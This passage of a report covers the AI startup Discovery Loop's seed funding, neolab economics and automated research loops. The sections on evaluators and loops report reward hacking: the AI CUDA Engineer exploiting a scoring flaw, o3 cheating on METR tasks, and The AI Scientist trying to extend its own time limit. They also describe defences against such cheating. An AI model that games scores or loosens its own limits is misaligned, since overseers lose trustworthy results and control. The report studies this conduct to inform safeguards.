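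On the same assumption, investors got about 22% of Ineffable and about 17% of Thinking Machines. If the $10 billion valuation reported in August is right, Discovery Loop's investors got about 12%, so its founders gave up roughly half as much of their company as Silver did at Ineffable for a similar sum.

### What counts as a seed round

Companies, investors and reporters decide which rounds to call "seed", and nobody enforces a definition. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* treats this deal as another sign of how far AI companies have stretched the term. 虎嗅's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) argues that the names of rounds have lost their practical meaning. It counted at least nine AI companies that had passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding in 2026, which used to take about five years.

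The word "seed" is still useful in its ordinary sense of a company's first substantial sale of shares to outsiders. That definition sets no upper limit on the size of the round.

Safe Superintelligence fits the definition. Ilya Sutskever announced the company in June 2024, and it raised $1 billion within four months, according to a Radical Ventures essay on such companies. This was a seed round, whether or not it was called one, because it was the company's first and the company had no product.

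Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build AI that improves itself, raised $650 million in 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion ($4 billion pre-money). This was also a seed round if no outsider had made a substantial investment earlier. *Global AI Funding Tracker* (2026) lists the $4.65 billion valuation among amounts raised, so copying its figure would wrongly rank Recursive far above Thinking Machines.

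Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus is hard to compare with Discovery Loop. It started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion, according to *Early Stage VC Pulse* (2026), but part of that came from Bezos, who helps run the company. Founder money doesn't disqualify a round by itself, since Georges Harik, a founder of Humans&, co-led that company's seed. The comparison depends on how much outside investors contributed to Prometheus, which the company has not disclosed. If they supplied even a fifth of the money, their share was larger than Discovery Loop's whole round.

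Discovery Loop's round ranks second under a strict definition of a seed round, which requires a company's first substantial sale of shares, mostly to outsiders, that people called a seed at the time. It ranks third under a loose definition, which counts any company's first large funding before it has a product, because Prometheus then ranks first. Safe Superintelligence and Recursive raised too little to affect Discovery Loop's place under either definition. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a laboratory that raised $1 billion in nine months, which doesn't affect Discovery Loop's place either.

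A larger seed round could have escaped notice. FundingWatcher's *Seed stage startups list* (2026), with data to 30 November, lists Ineffable's seed as the largest of the previous 12 months, but it covers only startups whose latest round is a seed, so it would omit a company that raised a larger one and then raised again. Claims of records also deserve some suspicion, because in April *Early Stage VC Pulse* described a $1 billion round as the largest seed ever, nine months after Thinking Machines had raised twice as much.

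### The size of an ordinary seed round

FundingWatcher counts 9,907 startups that closed a seed round in those 12 months. They raised $41.7 billion in total, an average of about $4.2 million each, though a few giant rounds pull the average up. *Global AI Funding Tracker* gives a median of about $3 million, enough to pay ten people $200,000 a year for 18 months. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round is about 400 times the median.

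Discovery Loop's round also equals nearly half of all the seed money that startups raised in February 2026, which Fortune (2026) put at $2.6 billion. That total was about 11% lower than a year earlier, even though venture funding as a whole set a record that month. Giant seed rounds therefore don't show that young companies in general can raise money easily. In January, Fortune (2026) cited the data company Crunchbase's calculation that rounds of $100 million or more made up over 40% of the year's early-stage investment so far.

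Seed rounds were growing before the current boom, as Fortune (2025) noted while Thinking Machines was still seeking its $2 billion. According to a Crunchbase News article republished by CryptoRank, the share of seed rounds above $10 million rose from 2% in 2018 to 9%, and 27 seed rounds have exceeded $100 million since January 2025.

### Why these rounds are so large

Investors call companies like these neolabs. They are startups, usually founded by well-known researchers, that pursue a technical breakthrough before a product. In a report carried in Chinese by 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), the venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Only 16 disclosed any revenue. Radical's count is lower, at more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion, presumably because it defines the term more narrowly.

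Radical writes that compute typically takes "well over half" of a neolab's spending, and that money is no longer the main constraint. Labs now have more trouble securing guaranteed access to chips for several years ahead. Cloud companies more readily promise that access to customers who can clearly pay for it, so a startup has a reason to raise several years' money at once.

Leonis concludes that a high valuation is partly a recruiting tool, because it can help a startup hire the team that is supposed to justify it. Leonis estimates that probably only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead the training of a model near the frontier. To hire a senior one from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a startup may have to match a retention offer worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and it does this mostly with shares. A company valued at $10 billion can offer shares worth $10 million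 on paper by giving up 0.1% of the company, while one valued at $100 million would have to give up 10%.

Investors also fear missing a successful company. Turning down the next Anthropic would mean forgoing perhaps a hundred times what a fund would lose by backing a failure. Radical says that most neolabs will not reach the frontier but that one success "may justify the entire portfolio".

Neolabs also have no equivalent of the trial results that move a biotech company's price, so little restrains investors between rounds. Leonis observes that investors' enthusiasm in one round then becomes part of the evidence for a higher price in the next.

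Compute and pay seem to explain why these companies need hundreds of millions of dollars before they have anything to sell. They explain much less about the valuations, since a company could raise the same sum at a lower valuation by selling a larger share of itself. The valuations are due more to competition among investors.

### How long $1.2 billion would last

Discovery Loop has not published its costs, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The following ones are illustrative:

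- All $1.2 billion arrived as cash, and the company earns no revenue or interest.
- The staff stays at 43, and each person costs $1 million a year in cash, including benefits and office space.
- The company rents AI chips around the clock at $3 per chip per hour.
- It has no other costs.

| Chips rented | Compute per year | Total cost per year | Money lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $53 million | $96 million | 12.6 years |
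| 10,000 | $263 million | $306 million | 3.9 years |
| 30,000 | $788 million | $831 million | 1.4 years |

With 2,000 chips, compute makes up 55% of spending, which is hardly "well over half". Dean also says that the company runs experiments on a scale comparable with that of much larger organizations, so 2,000 chips seems too few, and about four years seems a reasonable central guess.

With 10,000 chips, doubling the staff would shorten the time the money lasts by about six months, while doubling the rental price would shorten it by almost two years. Google may charge Discovery Loop more or less than the $3 assumed here.

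*The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the venture firm NEA expects neolab investors to wait five to seven years for a first commercial signal. If Discovery Loop is typical and rents roughly 10,000 chips, it will have to raise more money before it can show that it has a business. If its research produces an agent that makes experiments easier to launch, the company would also be tempted to rent more chips and could use up its money sooner.

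### What became of the earlier companies

Thinking Machines has the longest record of the five, and it turned its seed money into products fairly quickly. It launched Tinker, a service for customizing AI models, in October 2025. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). In November it released a second version, with changes meant to make it easier for users to train further (孙, 2026, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*).

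Thinking Machines Lab had trouble keeping its people. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer at the time of the seed round, returned to OpenAI three months later with another co-founder, Luke Metz. About a third of the team had left by November 2026, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

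Thinking Machines Lab tried and failed to raise money at a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, about four times its seed valuation. In September 2026 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* then described a $5 billion round at $40 billion pre-money as under way on 5 November. Later that month, FutureSearch said the company had raised money at roughly $45 billion, which matches the sum of the pre-money valuation and the new investment.

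At that price, the seed investors have more than tripled their money on paper in about 16 months. But Nvidia was in talks to supply about half of the new money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia could get that money back through chip sales, much as Alphabet could through Discovery Loop's cloud bills. Nvidia's willingness to pay is therefore weaker evidence of what the shares are worth.

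Several others have also raised money, or come close to it, at much higher valuations:

- Safe Superintelligence reached $32 billion less than a year after its first $1 billion, still without a product. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in mid-2025.
- Project Prometheus was close to raising $10 billion at a $38 billion valuation in April 2026.
- Periodic Labs followed its $300 million seed with $500 million at $7.5 billion.

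AMI Labs is devoting its first year to research alone, and Recursive had no public model in September, according to 虎嗅. FundingWatcher lists no later round for Ineffable. It is unclear whether Humans& launched its product early in 2026 as planned.

None of these companies has failed, but that is weak evidence in their favour. A company that raises $1 billion and spends it over four years can't run out of money in the first year and a half, however badly its research goes. Their higher valuations are also weak evidence, because they reflect what new investors agreed to pay, not what anyone got back. Departures and missed launch dates are more informative this early, and the record on those is mixed. The comparison also covers fewer than ten companies, all of which raised money in the same boom, so one bad year for AI could hurt them all at once.

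### The warning of a bubble and the investors' reply

虎嗅 warns that investors price these companies first and look for proof afterwards, so valuations could fall sharply if a technical approach fails or a product is late. Radical, which led Discovery Loop's round, also warns that rivals may copy a new capability before its inventor can make money from it, and that the largest laboratories may overtake a startup in its own specialty. It adds that a startup may be unable to pay for its next round of compute without selling too much of its equity.

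Investors usually reply by pointing to OpenAI and Anthropic, which show that a new team can reach the frontier. But those two raised only $5.3 billion between them in the seven years from OpenAI's founding to the release of ChatGPT, by Radical's own count, while neolabs raised about seven times as much in a single year. The precedent doesn't show that investors do well when they pay today's prices to back dozens of teams at once.

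Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, think the value of AI laboratories is too concentrated. General-purpose laboratories make up 93.6% of the total private value, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence account for almost all of that share. Joshi and colleagues prefer neolabs that specialize in a field where they have data and tests that the largest laboratories lack. Discovery Loop doesn't fit this argument well because it is starting with AI research, which the largest laboratories know best, and would move into specialized fields only later.

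Leonis expects different kinds of investors to back different kinds of neolabs, rather than a general collapse. It puts 60 of its 119 neolabs, with 60% of the capital, in a group whose ideas are expensive to test and slow to earn money. The group includes companies working on self-improving AI and companies working on drug and materials discovery, so Discovery Loop would qualify on both grounds. Leonis thinks governments and very rich individuals suit such companies better than venture funds do, because they may value the technology for its own sake. It calculates that if a laboratory worth $32 billion that still needs $15 billion ended up worth $100 billion, it would return about 2.5 times an investor's money, while one worth $1 billion that needs another $300 million would return about 87 times with the same outcome.

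The investors also reply that talent limits their losses, because a larger company may pay for a failed neolab's team. Some investors therefore treat elite researchers as "an asset class in their own right", in the words of another Radical Ventures post. Successful neolabs can attract buyers too. In May 2026 the software company SAP bought Prior Labs, which specializes in AI for tables of data, and committed more than €1 billion.

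This protection is real but unreliable. Researchers can leave without anyone paying the shareholders, as many did at Thinking Machines. Radical also warns that there are few natural buyers, and that in some deals the buyer hires the staff and investors get little or nothing.

It also gets weaker as a company raises more. If Discovery Loop sold for $2 billion today, the seed investors could recover all of their $1.2 billion, provided their shares entitle them to be paid first. If the company raised another $5 billion and then sold for the same price, investors as a group would recover less than a third of their money.

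## How research can be run as an automated loop

Discovery Loop believes that its plan to automate the experimental loop will work for "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering.

The company has not published a design for its system. Dean says its custom infrastructure gives it full control over how experiments are written and when and where they run. But he has not said which AI models the system uses, how it picks its next experiment or how it scores the results. Other groups have published those details for their own systems, which all follow much the same basic cycle, so Discovery Loop's probably does too.

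Dean and Ghemawat were already using a small loop of this kind at Google. According to 张 in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean*, they were speeding up low-level software libraries and wrote instructions for an agent to measure the code's speed, improve the code, measure again and repeat.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the goal is to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in less time. One turn has six steps:

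1. An AI model proposes an experiment. It reads the goal, the current training program and the record of earlier attempts, then suggests a change, such as making larger adjustments to the network early in training. Models tend to return to familiar ideas, so a thousand proposals may contain far fewer than a thousand distinct ones.
2. An agent writes the code. It edits the training program and corrects errors until the program runs. The worst mistakes here produce no error message. If the agent accidentally applies the change to only half the network, the experiment tests a different idea from the one in the proposal.
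3. Ordinary software runs the experiment. It finds free machines, starts the job and restarts it after a crash. An agent that can edit its own code may also interfere with the limits on a run. In 2024 an early version of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, ran into a time limit and tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster.
4. An evaluator scores the result. The evaluator is the test by which the loop decides whether a result is better than the last. Here it would measure the training time and the accuracy on text that the model has not seen. An AI model may also read the logs and suggest why the change helped or failed. The score may be noisy, or the agent may find a way to cheat.
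5. The system stores the code, the score and often a note by the AI model on what it learned. A wrong note can do lasting harm. If a bug caused the failure but the note blames the idea, later proposals will avoid a good idea.
6. A search method, or the AI model itself, chooses which earlier result to build on next. It can waste effort by polishing one mediocre solution, or by dropping each idea too soon.

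Much of the time saved is waiting time. At a Stanford conference, Dean gave the example of an experiment that ends at two in the morning, with the researcher looking at it at eight, as reported in DeepTech's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026). An automated system could start the next experiment immediately. If the first experiment took six hours, the wait doubled the length of the cycle. Dean added that the computing still takes time, which limits how fast the loop can run.

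The simplest well-known version is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. First Break AI's tutorial *Autoresearch* reduces its cycle to four steps: propose, run, measure, and keep or revert. A person writes the instructions in one file. A second file, which the agent must not change, prepares the data and scores the results. The agent edits only the third file, which trains a small language model for five minutes at a time.

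Karpathy left the agent running for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20, or 3%, that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a useful gain of 11% on a program Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

### How a loop chooses its next experiment

Random search chooses each experiment independently of earlier results, so it is easy to run on many machines at once. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as a leading method for designing neural networks. Random search fails when good solutions are very rare.

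Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions, copies the better ones and varies the copies. The variations used to be random edits, but an AI model can now make them deliberately. The usual danger is that near-copies of one early success take over the population, so designers keep several separate populations or remove old members.

In tree search, each experiment branches off an earlier one. The system records how well each branch has done and how often that branch has been tried. It spends most of its effort on the best branches but occasionally returns to rarely tried ones in case their early results were unlucky.

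A system can also choose the experiments it predicts will be most surprising, meaning those most likely to change its conclusions. This is useful when nobody has specified a goal. Carnegie Mellon University describes a related method, active learning, in which a system requests new data, such as an experimental measurement, instead of learning from a fixed collection.

AutoDS combines tree search with surprise. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, describe a system that receives a dataset and the means to run Python programs, but no research question. It works as follows:

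1. Start at the top of the tree and move down it, at each fork taking the branch with the highest value of (surprises ÷ visits) + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) ÷ visits). The first term favours branches that have produced surprises. The second favours neglected branches, and the constant C sets how strongly.
2. At the chosen point, show a language model the earlier hypotheses and results along that branch, and ask for a new hypothesis. Each point may have only a few offshoots at first and gains more as visits accumulate, so the search does not pour everything into one spot.
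3. Ask the model repeatedly whether the new hypothesis is true, and count the answers.
4. Have an agent write and run a program that tests the hypothesis on the data. Then show the model the result and ask again.
5. Record a surprise if the model's average belief has crossed 50%.
6. Update the counts all the way up the branch, and repeat until the system has tested 500 hypotheses.

AutoDS estimates the belief by starting from complete uncertainty and updating on the model's answers. If k of n answers are "true", the average belief is (1 + k) ÷ (2 + n). Suppose 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the test, so the belief is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. After the test, only 1 of 10 is "true". AutoDS pools both sets of answers, so the belief falls to 10 ÷ 22, or about 45%, and it records a surprise. Even if the number of "true" answers had dropped from 8 to 3, the belief would have been about 55%, and the result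 would not have counted as a surprise.

Across 21 datasets in fields such as biology and economics, AutoDS found 5–29% more surprising results than its competitors. Human experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of these results. But a surprising result may be false or unimportant, and it can come from a coding error or a chance pattern in the data.

AutoDS had a modest advantage over a competing method that generated every hypothesis without seeing any other result, which suggests that learning from earlier experiments helped less than one might expect. But these experiments were quick analyses of existing data, and the benefit could be much larger where each discovery makes the next one possible.

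### What parallel experiments gain and lose

Jacobs and Rosenberg contrast people running experiments one after another with AI running thousands at once. Suppose a project needs 10,000 experiments of six hours each. They would take 60,000 hours, or about 6.8 years, if run one at a time, but only 60 hours if run in ten batches of 1,000. The computing costs the same either way, $180,000 if each experiment uses one chip at $3 an hour.

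But the faster schedule leaves far fewer chances to change course based on what has been learned. When experiments run one at a time, each can draw on all the earlier ones, so there are 10,000 chances. The 1,000 experiments in a batch start together and can draw only on earlier batches, which reduces the number to ten.

The effect of running experiments in batches depends on whether separate discoveries work together. Suppose one experiment in 100 yields a change that makes a program 1% faster. If 10,000 experiments run one at a time, they yield 100 such changes, each added to the last, and the program ends up about 2.7 times as fast (1.01 to the power of 100). If they run in ten batches of 1,000, each batch produces ten changes. The final result is the same if all ten work together. If they conflict and the system can keep just one from each batch, the program ends up only about 10% faster.

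Karpathy reported that the gains from about 20 autoresearch changes added up when the changes were combined. Gains from larger changes often don't, because there may be no sensible way to combine two designs for a whole network.

A system can start a new experiment whenever a machine becomes free, using every result so far, rather than wait for a whole batch to finish. This helps when some experiments finish early. But if each experiment takes six hours, a sequence in which each builds on the last can include at most ten experiments in 60 hours, however many machines the company rents.

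Shorter experiments are the better solution. A system could run 1,000 candidates for one hour and continue only the best 100 for the remaining five hours, using 1,500 machine-hours instead of 6,000. According to DeepTech, Google's researchers did something similar with Gemini, testing ideas in many small experiments and putting the successful ones into the next model. However, an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a good idea that starts slowly may be dropped.

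The number of experiments Discovery Loop runs at once is a poor measure of how fast it learns, because its speed also depends on how long each experiment takes. The company has not disclosed how long that is.

### From neural architecture search to AutoML-Zero

Le, one of the founders, has worked on automated loops for about ten years. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Le used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller generated each design layer by layer. The system then trained a network with that design and measured its accuracy on images not used in training. If the accuracy was high, the system adjusted the controller to make similar designs more likely.

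Zoph and Le tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. The system trained 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics chips at once. Its best network made errors on 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best comparable human design. The search took 28 days, according to a later paper by Zoph, Le and colleagues, so one chip would have needed about 61 years. The gain was small for so much computing, but the experiment showed that a program could match specialists at designing networks.

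A hundred copies of the controller ran in parallel. Each tested eight network designs at a time and sent its results to a shared store without waiting for the other 99. This gave the search about 1,600 updates, compared with 16 if it had waited for all 800 tests to finish before each update.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, including Le, then compared the controller with evolution in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). Their evolutionary method picked 25 designs at random from a population of 100, copied the best of them with one change, and discarded the oldest design in the population. On the same hardware, evolution found good designs sooner than the controller did, and both beat random search. Discarding the oldest design, even if it was the best, helped because a design that scored well by luck soon lost its influence unless its descendants also scored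 well.

In both projects, people had supplied the building blocks, such as layers already known to work on images. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real, Liang and colleagues, again including Le, removed most of that help. Each program had three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from examples. All three started empty, and evolution filled them by adding, deleting and changing basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two numbers or taking an average.

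Acceptable programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, so random search had little chance of finding one on the harder tasks. Evolutionary search still rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. On simple tasks made from CIFAR-10, in which a program had to tell two kinds of picture apart, the best evolved program was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a small hand-designed network.

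Most of AutoML-Zero's random edits broke the program or did nothing, so it had to test enormous numbers of them, which was practical only because the tasks were tiny. According to DeepTech, Dean told the Stanford conference that architecture search once needed complicated programs to define what it could try, but a researcher can now describe the goal in ordinary language. A language model can also propose edits that are more likely to work than random ones.

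### The strongest systems of 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines language models with evolutionary search. A user marks the parts of a program to improve and supplies the code that scores it. A fast Gemini model suggests many edits, and a stronger one suggests fewer, better edits. The system scores the new programs, discards weak ones after quick tests, and shows the models a varied selection of good ones as examples for the next round.

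Novikov and colleagues reported the results in *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

- Asked for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), it found a method for 4×4 grids of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's famous 1969 method takes 49.
- On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.
- Asked to improve how Google assigns jobs to machines, it found a rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.
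- It sped up a piece of the code that trains Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%.

Google did not publish the total cost of AlphaEvolve. The system needed thousands of suggestions from its models per problem, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions. Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops* describes Google's main advantage as its ability to test ideas inside its own systems and use the successful ones in the next round. Discovery Loop has a much smaller operation to test ideas on.

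Similar programs are now free to use. Researchers at UC Berkeley tried three of them, GEPA, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on ten problems in networking, databases and other computer systems, with at most 100 rounds per run. Earlier, the group used OpenEvolve to search for code that spreads work evenly across the chips that run a large AI model. The search took about five hours and cost less than $10, and the resulting code did this about five times as fast as an AI laboratory's in-house code. Dean and Ghemawat's specialty therefore seems to suit these loops well, but a small team can also run one without funding on the scale of Discovery Loop's.

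In June 2026 Recursive Superintelligence presented the first results of its own system. According to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a collection of social media posts, the system set records on three tests, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Recursive said the system had invented the ideas and the code, and that the company was releasing both so others could check them.

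Other agents try to carry out a whole project and write the paper. Sakana's second version of The AI Scientist uses tree search to plan its experiments, and costs roughly $20 to $25 a run, by the project's own estimate. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored highly enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers beforehand. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a startup called Autoscience also got a paper through peer review at an ICLR workshop in 2025. Workshops have much lower standards than the main conference, and the one Sakana chose accepted about 70% of submissions. These papers show that an agent can finish a project, but not that the project was worth doing.

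In *DeepScientist* (2025), Weng and colleagues asked a system of the same name to beat the best published methods on three AI problems, and it did so on all three. It generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21, or about 2%, led to real progress. The work took more than 20,000 chip-hours, or nearly 1,000 for each success. At $3 per chip-hour, each success cost about $2,900, much less than a researcher's monthly salary, which makes the low success rate tolerable. Physical experiments usually cost more, though researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have built an automated loop for studying yeast (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

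### Why everything rests on the evaluator

A computer can check the answer in each of AlphaEvolve's successes. Anyone can multiply two grids by the new method and compare the result with the old method's. Similarly, 张 reports Dean saying that agents are good at translating software from one programming language to another because the original program is an extremely clear specification. An evaluator can give both versions the same inputs and see whether the outputs match.

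Much of research has no such test. Fei-Fei Li, who has invested in Discovery Loop, asked Dean at Stanford whether its approach would favour experiment over theory, since Newton and Einstein made advances through reasoning and mathematics. According to DeepTech, Dean replied that an automated system could also propose theories from existing data and keep looking for simpler ones that explain more. That seems possible, but the system would need a score for how well a theory explains the data, and a bad score might reward a formula that fits old data closely but fails on new data.

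Even with an unbiased evaluator, a loop that runs enough experiments will mistake some random variation for improvement. Suppose 1,000 changes to a program have no effect, but random variation typically moves each accuracy score by 0.1 percentage points. The best of the thousand will usually score about 0.3 points higher than the original. The loop will keep that change, build on it and perhaps record a false explanation for its higher score. The remedy is to rerun the apparent winners on fresh data, which takes more time and money.

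Reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure, does more damage. In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for speeding up code on graphics chips, and reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive programs was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the scoring code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

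The system produced programs that cheated, without being told to, because it tried many programs and kept the ones with the highest scores. A program that skips the work can easily outscore one that does it. Running more experiments therefore makes a weak evaluator less reliable. For example, if one proposal in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a loop of 10,000 experiments will produce about ten that do, and they may well take the top ten places.

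Capable models also cheat deliberately. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. On one task, where the goal was to make a training program faster, it cheated in all 21 attempts.

Developers can make cheating harder by putting the scoring code where agents can't edit it, keeping some tests secret and having people read the best solutions. Google Research's *Science One Framework* includes an audit for agents that write papers. The audit reruns the submitted code to see whether it produces the reported score. It also inspects the code for signs that it exploits the scoring method or reads the answers from a file. These checks catch known tricks more reliably than new ones.

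Cheating could also spread between agents, because a loop passes on whatever scores well. If one agent finds a way to skip the work and its solution goes to the top of the list, other agents that read the best earlier solutions before proposing their own may copy the trick or look for similar ones.

Discovery Loop has built its coding tools around collaboration, so it has reason to worry that agents may copy invalid solutions from each other, though there is no public evidence that this has happened there. Agents could copy a solution even if it is marked as invalid, so the developers may have to remove it from the records those agents read.

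## Automating AI research first, and AI that improves itself

Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning because a computer can carry out the whole experiment. A chemist has to obtain materials, mix them and wait for an instrument to measure the result. A machine learning researcher changes a program, runs it on a chip and has another program score the result, sometimes within minutes.

According to Jacobs and Dean, the founders also plan to be "our own first customers" because using the system themselves will give them rapid feedback. If an agent wastes chips or misreads a log, the engineers who built it can notice and fix the problem the same day. The founders don't have to sell anything first or persuade a drug company to share its data.

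A gain in machine learning can also improve the system that found it. If the system finds a way to train models in 10% less time, Discovery Loop can use it in its next thousand experiments, which then cost less and finish sooner. A better battery might be worth far more money, but it wouldn't speed up the next battery experiment.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so its 1% cut in Gemini's training time was a small example of AI improving itself. At 1% a round, doubling the training speed would take about 70 rounds, so real feedback can still have little effect.

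One drawback of being your own customer is that engineers can stay fond of a tool that doesn't help because they built it, whereas an outside customer would stop paying for it. Success on Discovery Loop's own code would also be weak evidence that the system works on anyone else's.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussion of the company tends to run together three different things:

- **Automating experiments** means that software proposes, runs and scores them.
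- **Speeding up AI research** means that better models arrive sooner, whatever the reason. More staff or better chips can do it without any automation.
- **Recursive self-improvement** means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still, with little human work.

A company can automate thousands of experiments without getting better models any sooner if the experiments are poor or the results don't carry over to large models. Research can also speed up without becoming recursive. If AI makes researchers twice as fast but never speeds them up further, the pace of progress doubles once and then stays constant.

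The founders' stated mission is "to automate machine learning, science, and engineering to accelerate discoveries and progress". In December, Dean wrote that the company's infrastructure allows it to "automatically improve our systems" and that "we're starting to close the loop". That describes feedback, but he did not say that each improvement makes the next one come faster. He also described the mission as building systems that help researchers and engineers solve harder problems, which suggests that people would still be involved.

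The lead investor uses stronger language. Jacobs and Rosenberg write that the loop will run "all without human intervention", and Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* page says the AI "iterates recursively". In context, the second phrase means only that each experiment builds on the last, though it sounds like recursive self-improvement.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* listed Discovery Loop among the signs that labs and investors are organizing around AI's self-improvement loop. It reported that the company would first use its research system to improve its own AI architectures. That is a fair account of the plan, and a system that improves the models it runs on does have the structure of recursive self-improvement, whatever its makers call it. But that structure is easy to achieve, and Karpathy's autoresearch, which produced an 11% gain, has it too.

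### How much faster the whole becomes

Suppose one cycle of research takes ten days. Eight of them go on work that agents can do, such as writing code, starting runs and reading logs. The other two go on everything else. If agents do their part ten times faster, the eight days shrink to 0.8 and the cycle takes 2.8 days. The speed-up for the whole cycle is therefore

1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2) = 1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 3.6 times.

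Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Even if the agents did their share instantly, two days would remain, so research could never become more than five times as fast. Halving those two days, with the agents still only ten times faster, would cut the cycle to 1.8 days, a speed-up of about 5.6 times. Once agents are reasonably fast, a company gains most from speeding up the work they can't yet do.

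Much of what remains is waiting for compute. If a company's chips are busy around the clock, agents that write experiments faster only lengthen the queue. Large training runs are another obstacle, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Extra chips can shorten each step, but only up to a point.

The sum leaves out one benefit. When experiments take less work, people try different ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one Anthropic researcher, colleagues used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. But people probably skipped the less promising ideas, so the extra experiments are likely to be worth less on average than the ones they would have run anyway.

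The same caution applies to counts of code, which AI companies like to publish. A forum discussion of a note by Thomas Kwa of METR uses the example of researchers who spend half their time coding and need a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code. Even if coding took no time, their output would only double. If a company reports a much larger increase, either AI has sped up the other work too, or people are producing code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. One participant described the second case, in which a team tests ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before.

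### When feedback compounds and when it fades

Feedback compounds only if each generation of AI takes less time to develop than the one before. That depends on how much research the next generation needs. In the illustration below, the first generation takes 12 months, and research is 1.5 times as fast with each new model as with the previous one.

| Research needed for each new generation | Months taken by the first four generations |
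| --- | --- |
| The same each time | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |
| The same each time, plus a training run that always takes 3 of the months | 12, 9, 7, 5.7 |
| 1.5 times as much each time | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Twice as much each time | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 |

If each generation needs the same amount of research and nothing else slows progress, each takes so much less time than the last that an unlimited number would fit into 36 months. Nobody should take that literally, but this arithmetic is behind talk of an "intelligence explosion". A fixed three-month training run is enough to prevent it, since no generation could take less time than that. If research gets harder as fast as AI speeds it up, progress stays steady, even though every model helps build its successor.

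There are good reasons to expect ideas to get harder to find. People take the easy gains first, and a training program that researchers have already tuned has fewer left. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method came 56 years after Strassen's and saved one multiplication out of 49. But a new approach can make new easy gains possible, as deep learning did, and better models may find ideas that people would have missed. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which row of the table fits AI research.

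### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

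- In the main analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

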